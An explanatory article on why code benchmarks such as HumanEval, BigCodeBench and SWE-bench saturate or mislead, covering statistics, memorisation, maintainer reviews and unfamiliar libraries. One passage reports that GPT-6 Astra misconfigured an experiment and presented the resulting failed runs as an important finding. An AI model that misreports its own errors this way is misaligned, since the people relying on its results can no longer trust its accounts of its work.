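The first rule depends only on the ceiling and the other two only on the spread, so none is enough on its own.

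### Comparing models task by task

The index is calculated as if each model had taken a different test, but the models all attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval to show how much precision can be gained by taking this into account. Suppose two models each solve about half of the 164 tasks. If one knows only their overall scores from a single run, the scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Comparing the models task by task lowers this threshold to 8 points, and so does averaging many answers to each task. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

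Averaging over several answers per task reduces the noise from the models' own randomness. The rest of the noise comes from the choice of tasks, since another 164 equally suitable tasks would have produced somewhat different scores. More answers to the same tasks don't reduce this noise, but comparing the models task by task does. Whether two models are "indistinguishable" therefore depends partly on how carefully one compares them.

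Sharifloo and colleagues ran each model only once, but their data allow a rough task-by-task comparison of Llama and Claude on BigCodeBench-Hard. They group the failed tasks by how many models failed them and report how many tasks in each group each model failed. These counts imply that Llama and Claude had different results on between 18 and 40 tasks. Llama's lead of eight is most convincing if the number is 18, with Llama solving 13 of those tasks and Claude five. Even then, the lead isn't significant, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

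This method reaches a limit when scores are close to 100%. The clearest possible win is one in which the better model solves every task that the other solves, plus a few more. If two equally good models differ on five tasks, the probability that one of them wins all five is 2/32, or 6.3%. With six tasks it is 2/64, or 3.1%, so a lead must be at least six tasks to be significant at the 5% level. But a model that scores 97% on HumanEval has failed only five, so a single run can't establish that any other model is better, even one with a perfect score. Repeated runs can reveal smaller differences in how reliably the models solve the last few tasks, provided that those tasks have correct tests.

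### Which benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues drew their 60 benchmarks mainly from 61 reports that AI developers released with their models between January 2022 and November 2025, and the rest from widely cited papers and targeted searches. All are text-only and have a public leaderboard. The set includes HumanEval and LiveCodeBench but not EvalPlus or BigCodeBench. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's top five scores and properties such as its age, size, answer format and who wrote the questions.

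S was at least 0.7 in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 in 14 of those. Because the values depend so much on the square root, the finding that "nearly half" of the benchmarks are saturated is best read as a result of this particular formula.

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and a small number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone has a modest effect, with the share of saturated benchmarks rising from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those over five, and the trend isn't statistically significant. The joint analysis explains 88% of the variation in S, but it uses many properties to fit only 60 benchmarks, so it may fit them much better than it would fit new ones.

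Age may have this effect because developers have had more time to tune their models to an old benchmark, and its questions have had more time to spread into training data. Older benchmarks may also be easier, because their builders wrote them for weaker models. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

The effect of size is partly built into the formula. If the benchmark in the first example had 16,400 tasks instead of 164 and the scores stayed at 97% and 94.5%, S would fall from 0.91 to 0.37. The finding is still meaningful, because larger tests measure small differences more precisely, but it doesn't show that large benchmarks stay difficult for longer.

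Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference to saturation. This is surprising, because secrecy is a common defence against contamination, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private (another version of the paper counts eight). If private benchmarks saturated as often as the whole set, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so even that result would not have been statistically significant. The finding therefore can't rule out a considerable benefit from secrecy. It is consistent with the point that a secret test also becomes too easy once models have learned the skill it measures.

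Several other apparent advantages shrink or disappear on closer inspection:

- **Languages:** benchmarks in several languages were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average compared with 49.
- **Answer format:** benchmarks with free-form answers did no better than those with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple choice.
- **Popularity:** widely cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after accounting for age.

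The evidence on expert-written tasks is harder to judge. According to the paper's abstract, they resist saturation, and the 24 expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. Some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, have remained unsaturated despite long exposure. However, the groups differ significantly in age, with the 18 crowdsourced benchmarks older on average, and expert authorship was not a consistent predictor in the joint analysis. MATH-500, which the study classes as expert-written, is one counterexample, with an S of 0.92. Experts may help mainly because they can write harder questions, in which case a hard benchmark from any other source should last just as long.

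All these results depend on public leaderboards, which often leave out the newest models and don't always test models the same way. A missing model can change S considerably, as the mixed group on HumanEval shows.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

If one benchmark can't separate the best models, a harder one may. The difficulty is that scores on two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, and few models have taken every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating the abilities of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that

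score = σ( α(C − D) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α measures how quickly the score rises as capability increases, and it is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. The score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle.

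Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point is arbitrary, so they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

The method needs models that have taken several of the same tests. If model A has taken tests X and Y, and model B has taken Y and Z, their scores on Y connect all three tests. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A saturated benchmark is still useful because its scores for older and weaker models help connect them to newer ones. Researchers can therefore follow progress over many years, although no single test covers the whole period.

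The scale can't recover differences between models that both score near the maximum on a test. Near the top of the curve, a small difference in scores means a large difference in capability. With a slope of 1, the gap between 94.5% and 97% corresponds to 0.63 units, while a gap of the same size around 50% corresponds to only 0.10. But the uncertainty grows as well. On 164 tasks, the standard error of the 0.63 is about 0.57, so the difference is 1.1 standard errors, the same as before the conversion. Placing these two models more precisely requires their scores on harder tests.

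BigCodeBench-Hard is puzzling because a score of 30% lies on the steep part of the curve, where differences in capability should show. If strong and weak models still get almost the same score, either the benchmark has a very low slope or it measures something that has little to do with general capability, such as guessing the expected column names. Ho and colleagues' data can't be used to tell which, because their 38 benchmarks include neither BigCodeBench nor HumanEval.

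Their method has other limits that matter for programming:

- **A single number for each model.** On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repair tasks from real software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A model's place on the general scale is therefore only a rough guide to how well it programs.
- **Faulty tasks.** The curve runs up to 100%. If errors in a benchmark limit a flawless model to 90%, the formula takes the missing ten points as a sign of limited capability.
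- **New benchmarks.** When hardly any model does well on a new test, most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think that their estimates of difficulty for such tests are probably too high.
- **Average scores.** The method uses one score per model and benchmark, so it can't identify the few tasks in an old benchmark that still separate the best models. Item response theory, the older statistical method that inspired it, does this with the result of every single question.

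*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) combines item response theory with records of how models reached their answers. The researchers simulated saturation by taking the tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved. They then had a language model compare pairs of successful attempts at these tasks and judge which came from the more capable model, and used these judgements to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder tasks. The average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than when they assumed every new model had the average capability of the earlier ones, which is the best guess if all scores are perfect. For programming tasks, the judge relied mainly on the models' written reasoning. Removing this reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, while removing the record of their tool use made no difference.

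The coding part of this experiment used longer tasks, in which a model takes many steps and leaves a long record. HumanEval's answers are a few lines long and may reveal much less. The method also failed in early 2025, when it would have been especially useful. Judgements based on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models to enter the comparison.

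## What can a near-perfect score hide?

A near-perfect score may hide nothing. If the tasks represent a skill fairly and the tests recognise good answers, a model that solves every task has mastered the skill. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, tests models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that they dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

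A model may pass HumanEval because it remembers the answers, or because the benchmark leaves out whatever the model is bad at. Some code also passes every test even though no project would accept it.

### Memory instead of skill

If memorised solutions inflate scores, models should do better on old problems than on new ones. *Unseen Horizons* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested this with problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programming interviews. A November 2023 preview of GPT-4 solved 96.7% of 90 problems from autumn 2018, but only 39.4% of 127 problems that appeared after its release. GPT-3.5 fell from 95.6% to 19.7%. The two sets weren't matched for difficulty, so memorisation may not account for the whole gap, but the new problems would have to be far harder for difficulty alone to explain GPT-4's 57-point drop.

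New problems soon end up in the training data of later models. Zhang and colleagues therefore built ObfusEval, a benchmark that disguises existing code and can disguise it differently once models have seen it. It contains 1,354 C functions from five open-source projects, including the database Redis and the image library libvips. Each prompt describes a function and lists the project code it needs, mixed with similar code it doesn't. The score is pass@5 on the project's own tests.

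The lightest disguise renames every function, variable and type. For example, Redis's `addReplyBulkCString`, which sends a piece of text to a client, becomes `appendResponseBulkCString`. A structural disguise moves the contents of helper functions into the function that calls them. For some tasks, in which the model completes a half-written function, engineers also rewrote the logic by hand without changing what it does. The table shows the average share of tasks solved before and after.

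| Disguise | Functions | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new names | 1,354 | 21.1 | 15.8 | 25.1% |
| new structure | 450 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 32.1% |
| new names and structure | 450 | 18.4 | 6.9 | 62.5% |
| new logic (completion tasks) | 159 | 19.6 | 16.6 | 15.3% |
| new names and logic (completion tasks) | 159 | 19.6 | 15.6 | 20.4% |

The 62.5% drop is large, but it starts from a score of only 18.4%. The average also gives each project the same weight, although Redis supplied 215 of the 450 functions and two other projects only about 30 each. Weighted by function count, the drop is 56%.

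It is also doubtful that the drop comes mostly from models no longer being able to rely on memorised code. The projects had changed all of these functions between May and December 2023, after the training data of GPT-3.5 and the older of two GPT-4 Turbo versions ended. These two models can't have memorised the final code, yet they lost 67% and 70% of their scores when given new names and structure. The newer GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which may have seen the code in training, lost 63% and 49%. If memory of the exact code were the main cause, these newer models should have lost more than the other two.

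The models may have remembered earlier versions of the same functions. But restructuring the code can also make a task harder for a reason unrelated to memory. The original Redis function sends an empty reply by calling `addReplyNull(c)`. The restructured solution calls `addReplyProto(c, "_\r\n", 3)` instead, which requires knowing the characters that Redis uses for an empty value. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't intend to make the code more complex, though they acknowledge that merging functions can make it longer.

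The compilation errors fit the memory explanation better. Of these errors, 31% were calls to undeclared functions and another 20% were references to nonexistent parts of a data structure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were using similar names from their training data instead of those in the prompt.

*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) defines a measure that could help to separate these causes. It compares results on plain code, on obfuscated code, and on obfuscated code that a further step has tried to restore. The rescue rate is

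rescue rate = (tasks solved in plain form, failed when obfuscated, solved after restoration) / (tasks solved in plain form, failed when obfuscated)

Suppose a model solves 100 tasks in plain form and 60 of them when obfuscated. If restoration recovers 30 of the 40 lost tasks, the rescue rate is 75%. When the restored code is readable but differs from the original, a high rescue rate suggests that the model had trouble reading the obfuscated code and didn't depend on a remembered copy. The degradation rate measures the harm done by restoration. If the model now fails three of the 60 tasks it had solved in both forms, the degradation rate is 5%.

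All four models in the ObfusEval experiment date from mid-2024 or earlier, so its figures are a poor guide to how much a 2026 model's score would drop.

### Missing topics and easy tasks

A model that has memorised nothing can still get a misleadingly high score if the benchmark tests only a small part of programming. *PythonSaga* is based on a large human review of HumanEval and MBPP, which found that both concentrate on a few programming concepts and leave out most others. The reviewers also found so many easy tasks that they thought the scores could exaggerate what models can do.

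If a model solves all 164 HumanEval tasks in one attempt each, its success rate on similar tasks is probably at least 98%, because a model with a 98.2% success rate would solve all of them only about 5% of the time (0.982¹⁶⁴ ≈ 0.05). But a model could get the same perfect score and still be hopeless at topics the benchmark leaves out, such as database or network programming.

*PythonSaga* offers a replacement with 185 handwritten prompts, spread evenly over 38 concepts. With about five prompts per concept, the result for any one concept is imprecise. A model that solves each prompt 55% of the time would still solve all five about once in 20 tries. The code models of early 2024 did badly on these prompts, and newer ones may do much better. Newer models don't affect the criticism of HumanEval and MBPP, because it concerns the tasks.

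More realistic benchmarks can be narrow too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of simple repairs. A high score is good evidence that a model can fix such bugs, but weaker evidence that it can add a large feature to a company's private code.

### Building on one's own code

HumanEval also asks for only one function at a time, while programmers often build on code they have just written. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) pairs each original task with a harder one. The model has to solve both and use its first solution in the second. A hypothetical follow-up to the prime number task might ask for the longest run of primes in a list.

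DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the follow-up tasks, together with solutions and test inputs. The researchers ran the solutions to get the expected outputs and fixed the mistakes by hand. For HumanEval Pro, 64.0% of the solutions worked in the first round, 98.8% in the second and all in the third. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of several models solved. For the last column, the prompt included one worked example.

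| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6 | 76.2 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, instruct | 92.7 | 70.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, base | 65.9 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruct | 70.7 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 43.9 | 37.2 | 39.6 |

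(The paper's text gives o1-mini 96.2% on HumanEval.)

The best models lost 13 to 23 points when given no example. Yu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use their own code, but the follow-up tasks are harder by design, so scores would have fallen anyway. Isolating the effect of reuse would require equally hard tasks that don't build on an earlier solution. The unfamiliar format probably also contributed, since one example recovered 8.6 of the 21.4 points that o1-mini had lost.

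The Qwen models provide better evidence that HumanEval scores can mislead. An instruct model is a base model trained further on requests and good responses. This training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 26.8 points on HumanEval but only 8.5 points on HumanEval Pro. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also gained 26.8 points on HumanEval, but its HumanEval Pro score fell by 3.7 points, or six tasks. HumanEval alone would suggest that the small model had become a much better programmer. Its training may have taught it mainly to answer short exercises in the expected form.

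HumanEval Pro's harder tasks did little to separate the best models. The top five score between 72.6% and 77.4%, for a saturation index of 0.92. On the original HumanEval, the top five score between 90.2% and 97.6%, for an index of 0.53. In 2024, HumanEval Pro left more room for improvement but was worse at ranking the leading models. All of the models compared are from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may score much closer to 100%.

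### Code that maintainers would reject

Tests check a program's results but not whether its code is easy to maintain, and they miss faults in situations they never create. Zhang and colleagues also reviewed a sample of 299 generated functions by hand and found such faults in code that had passed. One generated Redis function, which updates a server's port numbers, could crash because it didn't first check that the server's record exists. In libvips, a model replaced a fast image conversion with a slow loop over every pixel.

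Such faults matter to maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. The best figures on their judgements come from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

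The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, so rejections partly reflect taste or chance. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

The maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have satisfied the maintainers. Because there were only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, which is still substantial.

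Some patches failed review because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the bug. The test scores also hid differences between models. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, Claude Opus 4 had 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, so the three looked about equal. But according to METR, GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models at code quality.

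The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a human programmer can usually revise a patch after criticism and the models had only one attempt. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor. They also worked without the project's usual automatic checks, and METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests.

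The gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' scores may be growing. Test scores rose faster by 9.6 percentage points a year, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level. It falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best at their release are included. The most recent model in the study is from September 2025, and later ones may write code that maintainers like better.

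Tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. Maintainers in METR's study also reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 bugs, and METR found this problem for only one of them. In METR's sample, the tests accepted bad patches much more often than they rejected good ones.

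### Models with similar scores

Combining benchmarks doesn't necessarily reveal what each one misses. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores to place models on a common scale, using the approach of Ho and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

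In the October round of the same test, the best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earlier versions of these two, which averaged 65% each. This score is the share of criteria met on Epoch's marking sheet, not how much of the work was finished. Hong and colleagues noted that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which Astra presented as an important finding about the models.

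The tie at 65% is only weak evidence that the two models are equally good at this work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the round had 11 tasks, so a single task that one model does perfectly and the other fails completely changes the difference between their averages by nine points. Many of the tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, also have little to do with programming. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, including coding.

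An overall score can also hide a weakness in programming. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. (Differences this small need caution, since Mantell and Stewart give Fable's overall score as 166.) In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they rated it as bad at software engineering. A company choosing a model to write code could therefore pick the wrong one if it relied on the overall ranking.

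### Release and safety decisions

Developers also use benchmarks to decide whether a new model is ready for release and what safeguards it needs. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, OpenAI reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model finds its way in unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It says both scores are at the upper limit of what the tests can measure.

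A full score on a test of hacking ability is still useful for a safety decision. A developer who adds safeguards above a certain score knows that the model has passed that threshold, but not by how much. If the next model also scores 100%, it could be slightly or vastly better at hacking, and the test can't help the developer decide whether the old safeguards are still strong enough.

The faults described above can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. If a model remembers the answers to a hacking test, its developer may restrict it more than necessary. If the test covers only a few kinds of attack, the developer may miss a dangerous ability in another area, whatever the score.

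For an ordinary release, the main problem with a near-perfect score is that it can hide a decline in the model. The old and new versions might both solve 98% of HumanEval even though maintainers reject the new one's code more often. The benchmark would still reveal a serious breakdown, such as a model that no longer returns valid Python, so it can remain useful as a quick check before more demanding tests.

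A finer measure can sometimes keep the same tasks useful. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Two models with the maximum score could still differ in how many actions they need.

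## Why is it harder to write code for a library the model has not seen?

A model may know every library function in BigCodeBench from training. With an unfamiliar library, it has to find the right primitives (the functions and classes the library offers), read how they work, give each one the right type of data, and avoid inventing functions that resemble familiar ones. Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, measured the effect by renaming pandas and its functions in 101 short tasks. Codex's first-attempt success rate fell from 18.9% to 1.5%. Documentation often helps a great deal, but models from 2024 and earlier failed many tasks even when the prompt described exactly the primitives they needed.

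### The same task in two libraries

NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical arrays, has a function called `where` that chooses between two values according to a condition. This program uses it to replace negative numbers with zero:

```python
import numpy as np
a = np.array([3, -1, 4])
print(np.where(a > 0, a, 0))              # [3 0 4]
```

BeatNum is an invented copy of NumPy with different names, which Zan and colleagues made for one of their benchmarks. With their names, the program looks like this:

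```python
import beatnum as bn
a = bn.numset([3, -1, 4])
print(bn.filter_condition(a > 0, a, 0))   # [3 0 4]
```

The logic hasn't changed, but a model can now get the program wrong in several ways. If it uses NumPy's names, `bn.array` and `bn.where`, the program stops because neither function exists. If it looks through a list of BeatNum's functions instead, the name `filter_condition` may mislead it by suggesting that the function drops the numbers that fail the condition and returns `[3 4]`. A program that leaves out `numset` also fails, at `a > 0`, because Python can't compare a plain list with 0.

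Real libraries cause the same mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, asked DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to divide one array by another and put a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. The model had to use ndonnx, a library for array programs in the machine learning format ONNX. The prompt stated that `ndonnx.where` takes three arguments, but the model called it with one. NumPy's `where` also accepts a single argument, so the model was probably following the more familiar library. In another task it multiplied an array by a number without first converting the array to ndonnx's own type. (The goal, as printed in the paper, only mentions "an array", so a vague prompt may be partly to blame.)

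A model may invent a name that is very close to the real one. In an example from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026), a model passes `base_url` to a function in the web library w3lib. The function only accepts `baseurl`, so the program crashes.

### Benchmarks for private libraries

Many companies write libraries for internal use, which models trained elsewhere have no chance to learn. Researchers usually can't get access to these libraries either, so Zan and colleagues made three benchmarks with substitute libraries. TorchDataEval has 50 tasks for TorchData, a data-loading library newer than the training data of CodeGen, the open model they used. They also found no code on GitHub that used TorchData. MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval have 101 tasks each, adapted from existing pandas and NumPy benchmarks by changing the names.

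Renamed libraries are imperfect substitutes for unseen ones. Some of the new names are stranger than any a library's author would choose, which makes the tasks harder. In MonkeyEval, for example, the pandas function `any` became `whatever`. But the functions still work as they do in pandas and NumPy, so a model that recognizes them can reuse what it knows.

A library also stays unfamiliar only until model developers collect new training data. By then there are tutorials, forum answers and projects that use it, and the benchmark may be online too. The year after TorchDataEval came out, *ToolCoder* (2023) already listed it among the benchmarks for public libraries. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) found that models did fairly well on it and added a set of tasks adapted from real GitHub projects.

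Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for newer libraries that were useful in practice and easy to run, with active maintainers and usable documentation. Each library also needed enough primitives for tasks that combine several of them. They chose ndonnx and numba-cuda, which both first appeared in June 2024. Numba-cuda is a library for programming graphics processors (GPUs) in Python.

| | NdonnxEval | NumbaEval |
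|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 169 | 187 |
| Primitives in the library | 179 | 725 |
| Average primitives needed per task | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Average tests per task | 9.0 | 9.1 |

Five experienced programmers wrote the tasks. Two of them reviewed each task and its tests, and one wrote a reference solution to make sure the task was solvable.

### Checking that a library is new to a model

A model may know even a recently released library, so Zhang and colleagues also tested this directly. They gave three small models the name of each primitive and asked for its signature, the exact list of its parameters. The best first-try success rate was 0.2% for ndonnx and 7.3% for numba-cuda, where some signatures are simple enough to guess. This is a strict test, because a model may be able to use a function even if it can't list every parameter.

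Although numba-cuda was released recently, a model may have learned a good deal of it from older code, because the library continues a module from the much older Numba package and keeps the import name `numba.cuda`. The error counts are consistent with this. Without documentation, the three models invented 26% of their calls to ndonnx but only 8% of their calls to numba-cuda.

Benchmark makers can also run the tasks without documentation. A high score then means that the model either knows the library or can solve the tasks without using it. Zhang and colleagues found some tasks that models solved in ordinary Python.

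Another option is to test models on libraries or changes invented for the purpose. Asper-Bench comes with its own library, while Su, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *EVOR*, altered SciPy and TensorFlow instead of using real updates that a model might have seen. But invented changes aren't always realistic. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) makes this criticism of CodeUpdateArena, a benchmark whose tasks are written by language models. One of its tasks relies on a made-up `reverse` option for NumPy's sorting function `argsort`. Invented libraries also stop being new once their documentation and tasks get into training data.

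### How much does documentation help?

One objection to these benchmarks is that a developer would give the model the documentation. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of documentation with prompts that contained the signature and a description of every primitive a task needed, and no others, so the model didn't have to search. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt. The "trained" columns are for models that had practised with the library beforehand and received no documentation.

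| Model | NdonnxEval, no documentation | With documentation | Trained | NumbaEval, no documentation | With documentation | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 8.1 | 13.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.4 | 38.1 | 48.2 | 10.6 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.0 | 48.6 | – | 35.9 | 44.2 | – |
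| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2 | 37.9 | – | 30.0 | 39.0 | – |

Documentation raised scores by 11 to 29 percentage points on NdonnxEval, but by only 5 to 9 on NumbaEval. The title "To See is Not to Master" means that a model can be given the right description of a function and still be unable to use it properly.

The errors show where documentation helps. On NdonnxEval, it reduced the share of invented calls by the three smaller models from 26% to under 2%. But their programs used only 47% of the primitives in the reference solutions, up from 21%, although the prompt listed all of them. Documentation therefore almost stopped the models from making up functions, but it often didn't get them to use the right ones. (A correct program can sometimes do without a listed primitive, so not every omission is a mistake.)

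The scores alone don't show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the library, because GPU programming is hard with any library and Zhang and colleagues didn't test equally difficult tasks with a familiar one. Their training experiment is more informative, since it shows what the same models can do after some practice.

Their method, PriCoder, has the model write its own exercises. The model reads the descriptions of one to five primitives, favoring those that earlier exercises rarely used, and writes a task and a solution. It later merges two or three finished exercises into a more varied one. PriCoder discards solutions that aren't valid Python, fail tests the model wrote, or are rejected by a language model judge. In an analysis of the ndonnx exercises, the tests removed 56% to 85% of the solutions they were run on. The model then trains on the remaining exercises, 20,000 for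 ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

Training raised the first-attempt scores by 14 to 28 percentage points. It beat documentation in five of the six comparisons, so models could learn to do many of the tasks that they failed with documentation. When Qwen trained on exercises for numba-cuda, its score on NdonnxEval hardly changed, at 23.6%, so the improvement doesn't come from getting used to the format of the tasks. Training modestly lowered scores on ordinary programming, by up to 6.4 points on HumanEval and MBPP.

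The results support the title's claim for these models, with some qualifications. Documentation helped, and Qwen did better on NdonnxEval with documentation than with training. The kind of information also mattered, since four worked examples from the training exercises raised Qwen's score on NumbaEval to 31.0%, more than the descriptions did. All five models are from 2024 or earlier and had to answer without running code, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a current coding agent would do.

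### Libraries that change after training

A library the model has seen can become partly unfamiliar when its developers change it. The model then has to learn the new interface and stop using the old one. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), earlier research found that models recommend outdated functions mainly because their training data is not recent enough.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. They asked eleven models with older training data to write a short example of each new usage. With only a brief note about the change, 75% of the programs made some attempt to follow it, and 43% of those ran without an error. Full documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. When the models also had to reason first and check their own code, 74%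 of the programs that followed the change ran. A program that runs without an error may still produce a wrong result.

Models did worst on changes to existing functions. Even with documentation, only 58% of their programs for these changes ran, compared with 64% for new functions and 77% for replacements of outdated ones. A new parameter in a familiar function may be easy to miss. Many of the replacements, on the other hand, were older functions that the models had already seen.

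Once models had documentation and instructions to check their work, they rarely fell back completely on the old function, doing so in only about 32 of the 2,970 programs. Among the programs that didn't run even though the model tried to follow a change, 27% had the wrong parameters, some of which may have come from the old interface.

A recent model can also have trouble with older versions of a library. Le-Anh and colleagues built VersionExec from 316 BigCodeBench tasks, which they ran with older and newer versions of the same libraries. Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, solved 41.4% of the tasks with the newer versions and 31.5% with the older ones when it wasn't told which versions to write for. Naming the library and its version raised the scores to 44.3% and 35.3%. Adding official documentation instead gave 40.4% and 35.6%, so the score with the newer versions was slightly lower than with no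 help.

Excerpts from the libraries' source code worked best, at 46.3% and 37.7%. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that Qwen's score on NumbaEval dropped from 25.0% to 5.1% when they added the source code of the required primitives to the descriptions. The results may differ because Le-Anh and colleagues' system selects relevant parts of the code and keeps the whole prompt under 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words.

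*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on library versions that most of them had probably seen in training. Each of its 328 tasks names a version, and the model has to recall that version's interface. The best models of mid-2025 solved 48% to 51% of the tasks. In one task, GPT-4o mini used the parameter `bw` to set the width of a smoothing curve in the plotting library Seaborn, but version 0.13.0 had replaced `bw` with two other parameters. The test rejected the program for using an outdated parameter. Libraries often keep such parameters working for a while, so the scores may slightly understate how many programs would run.

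### Searching and running code

In practice, the model has to search for the primitives it needs instead of being given an exact list, and simple search systems do this badly. The three systems that Zhang and colleagues tested found at most 23% of the required primitives for NdonnxEval and at most 10% for NumbaEval. On NdonnxEval, DeepSeek-Coder did worse with the search results than without them.

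Irrelevant documentation can also make models fail easy tasks. Qwen's score on HumanEval fell from 85.4% to 59.0% when a search system added pages about numba-cuda to every prompt. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B wrote GPU code to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case or all upper case. Current models may be better at ignoring such pages or at deciding whether to search.

Searching works better when the model can also run its code. The system of Su and colleagues writes a draft, runs it, and uses the error messages to write a new search query. It also saves working code and errors for later searches. It stops when the program runs successfully or produces the same error in three consecutive rounds, with a limit of 30 rounds. ChatGPT solved 11.1% of the tasks for the altered TensorFlow library without help, 33.3% with a single search of the documentation, and 53.3% with this system.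 For the altered SciPy, the figures were 17.6%, 32.4% and 37.9%. (There were only 45 TensorFlow tasks, so the last step there amounts to nine more solved tasks.)

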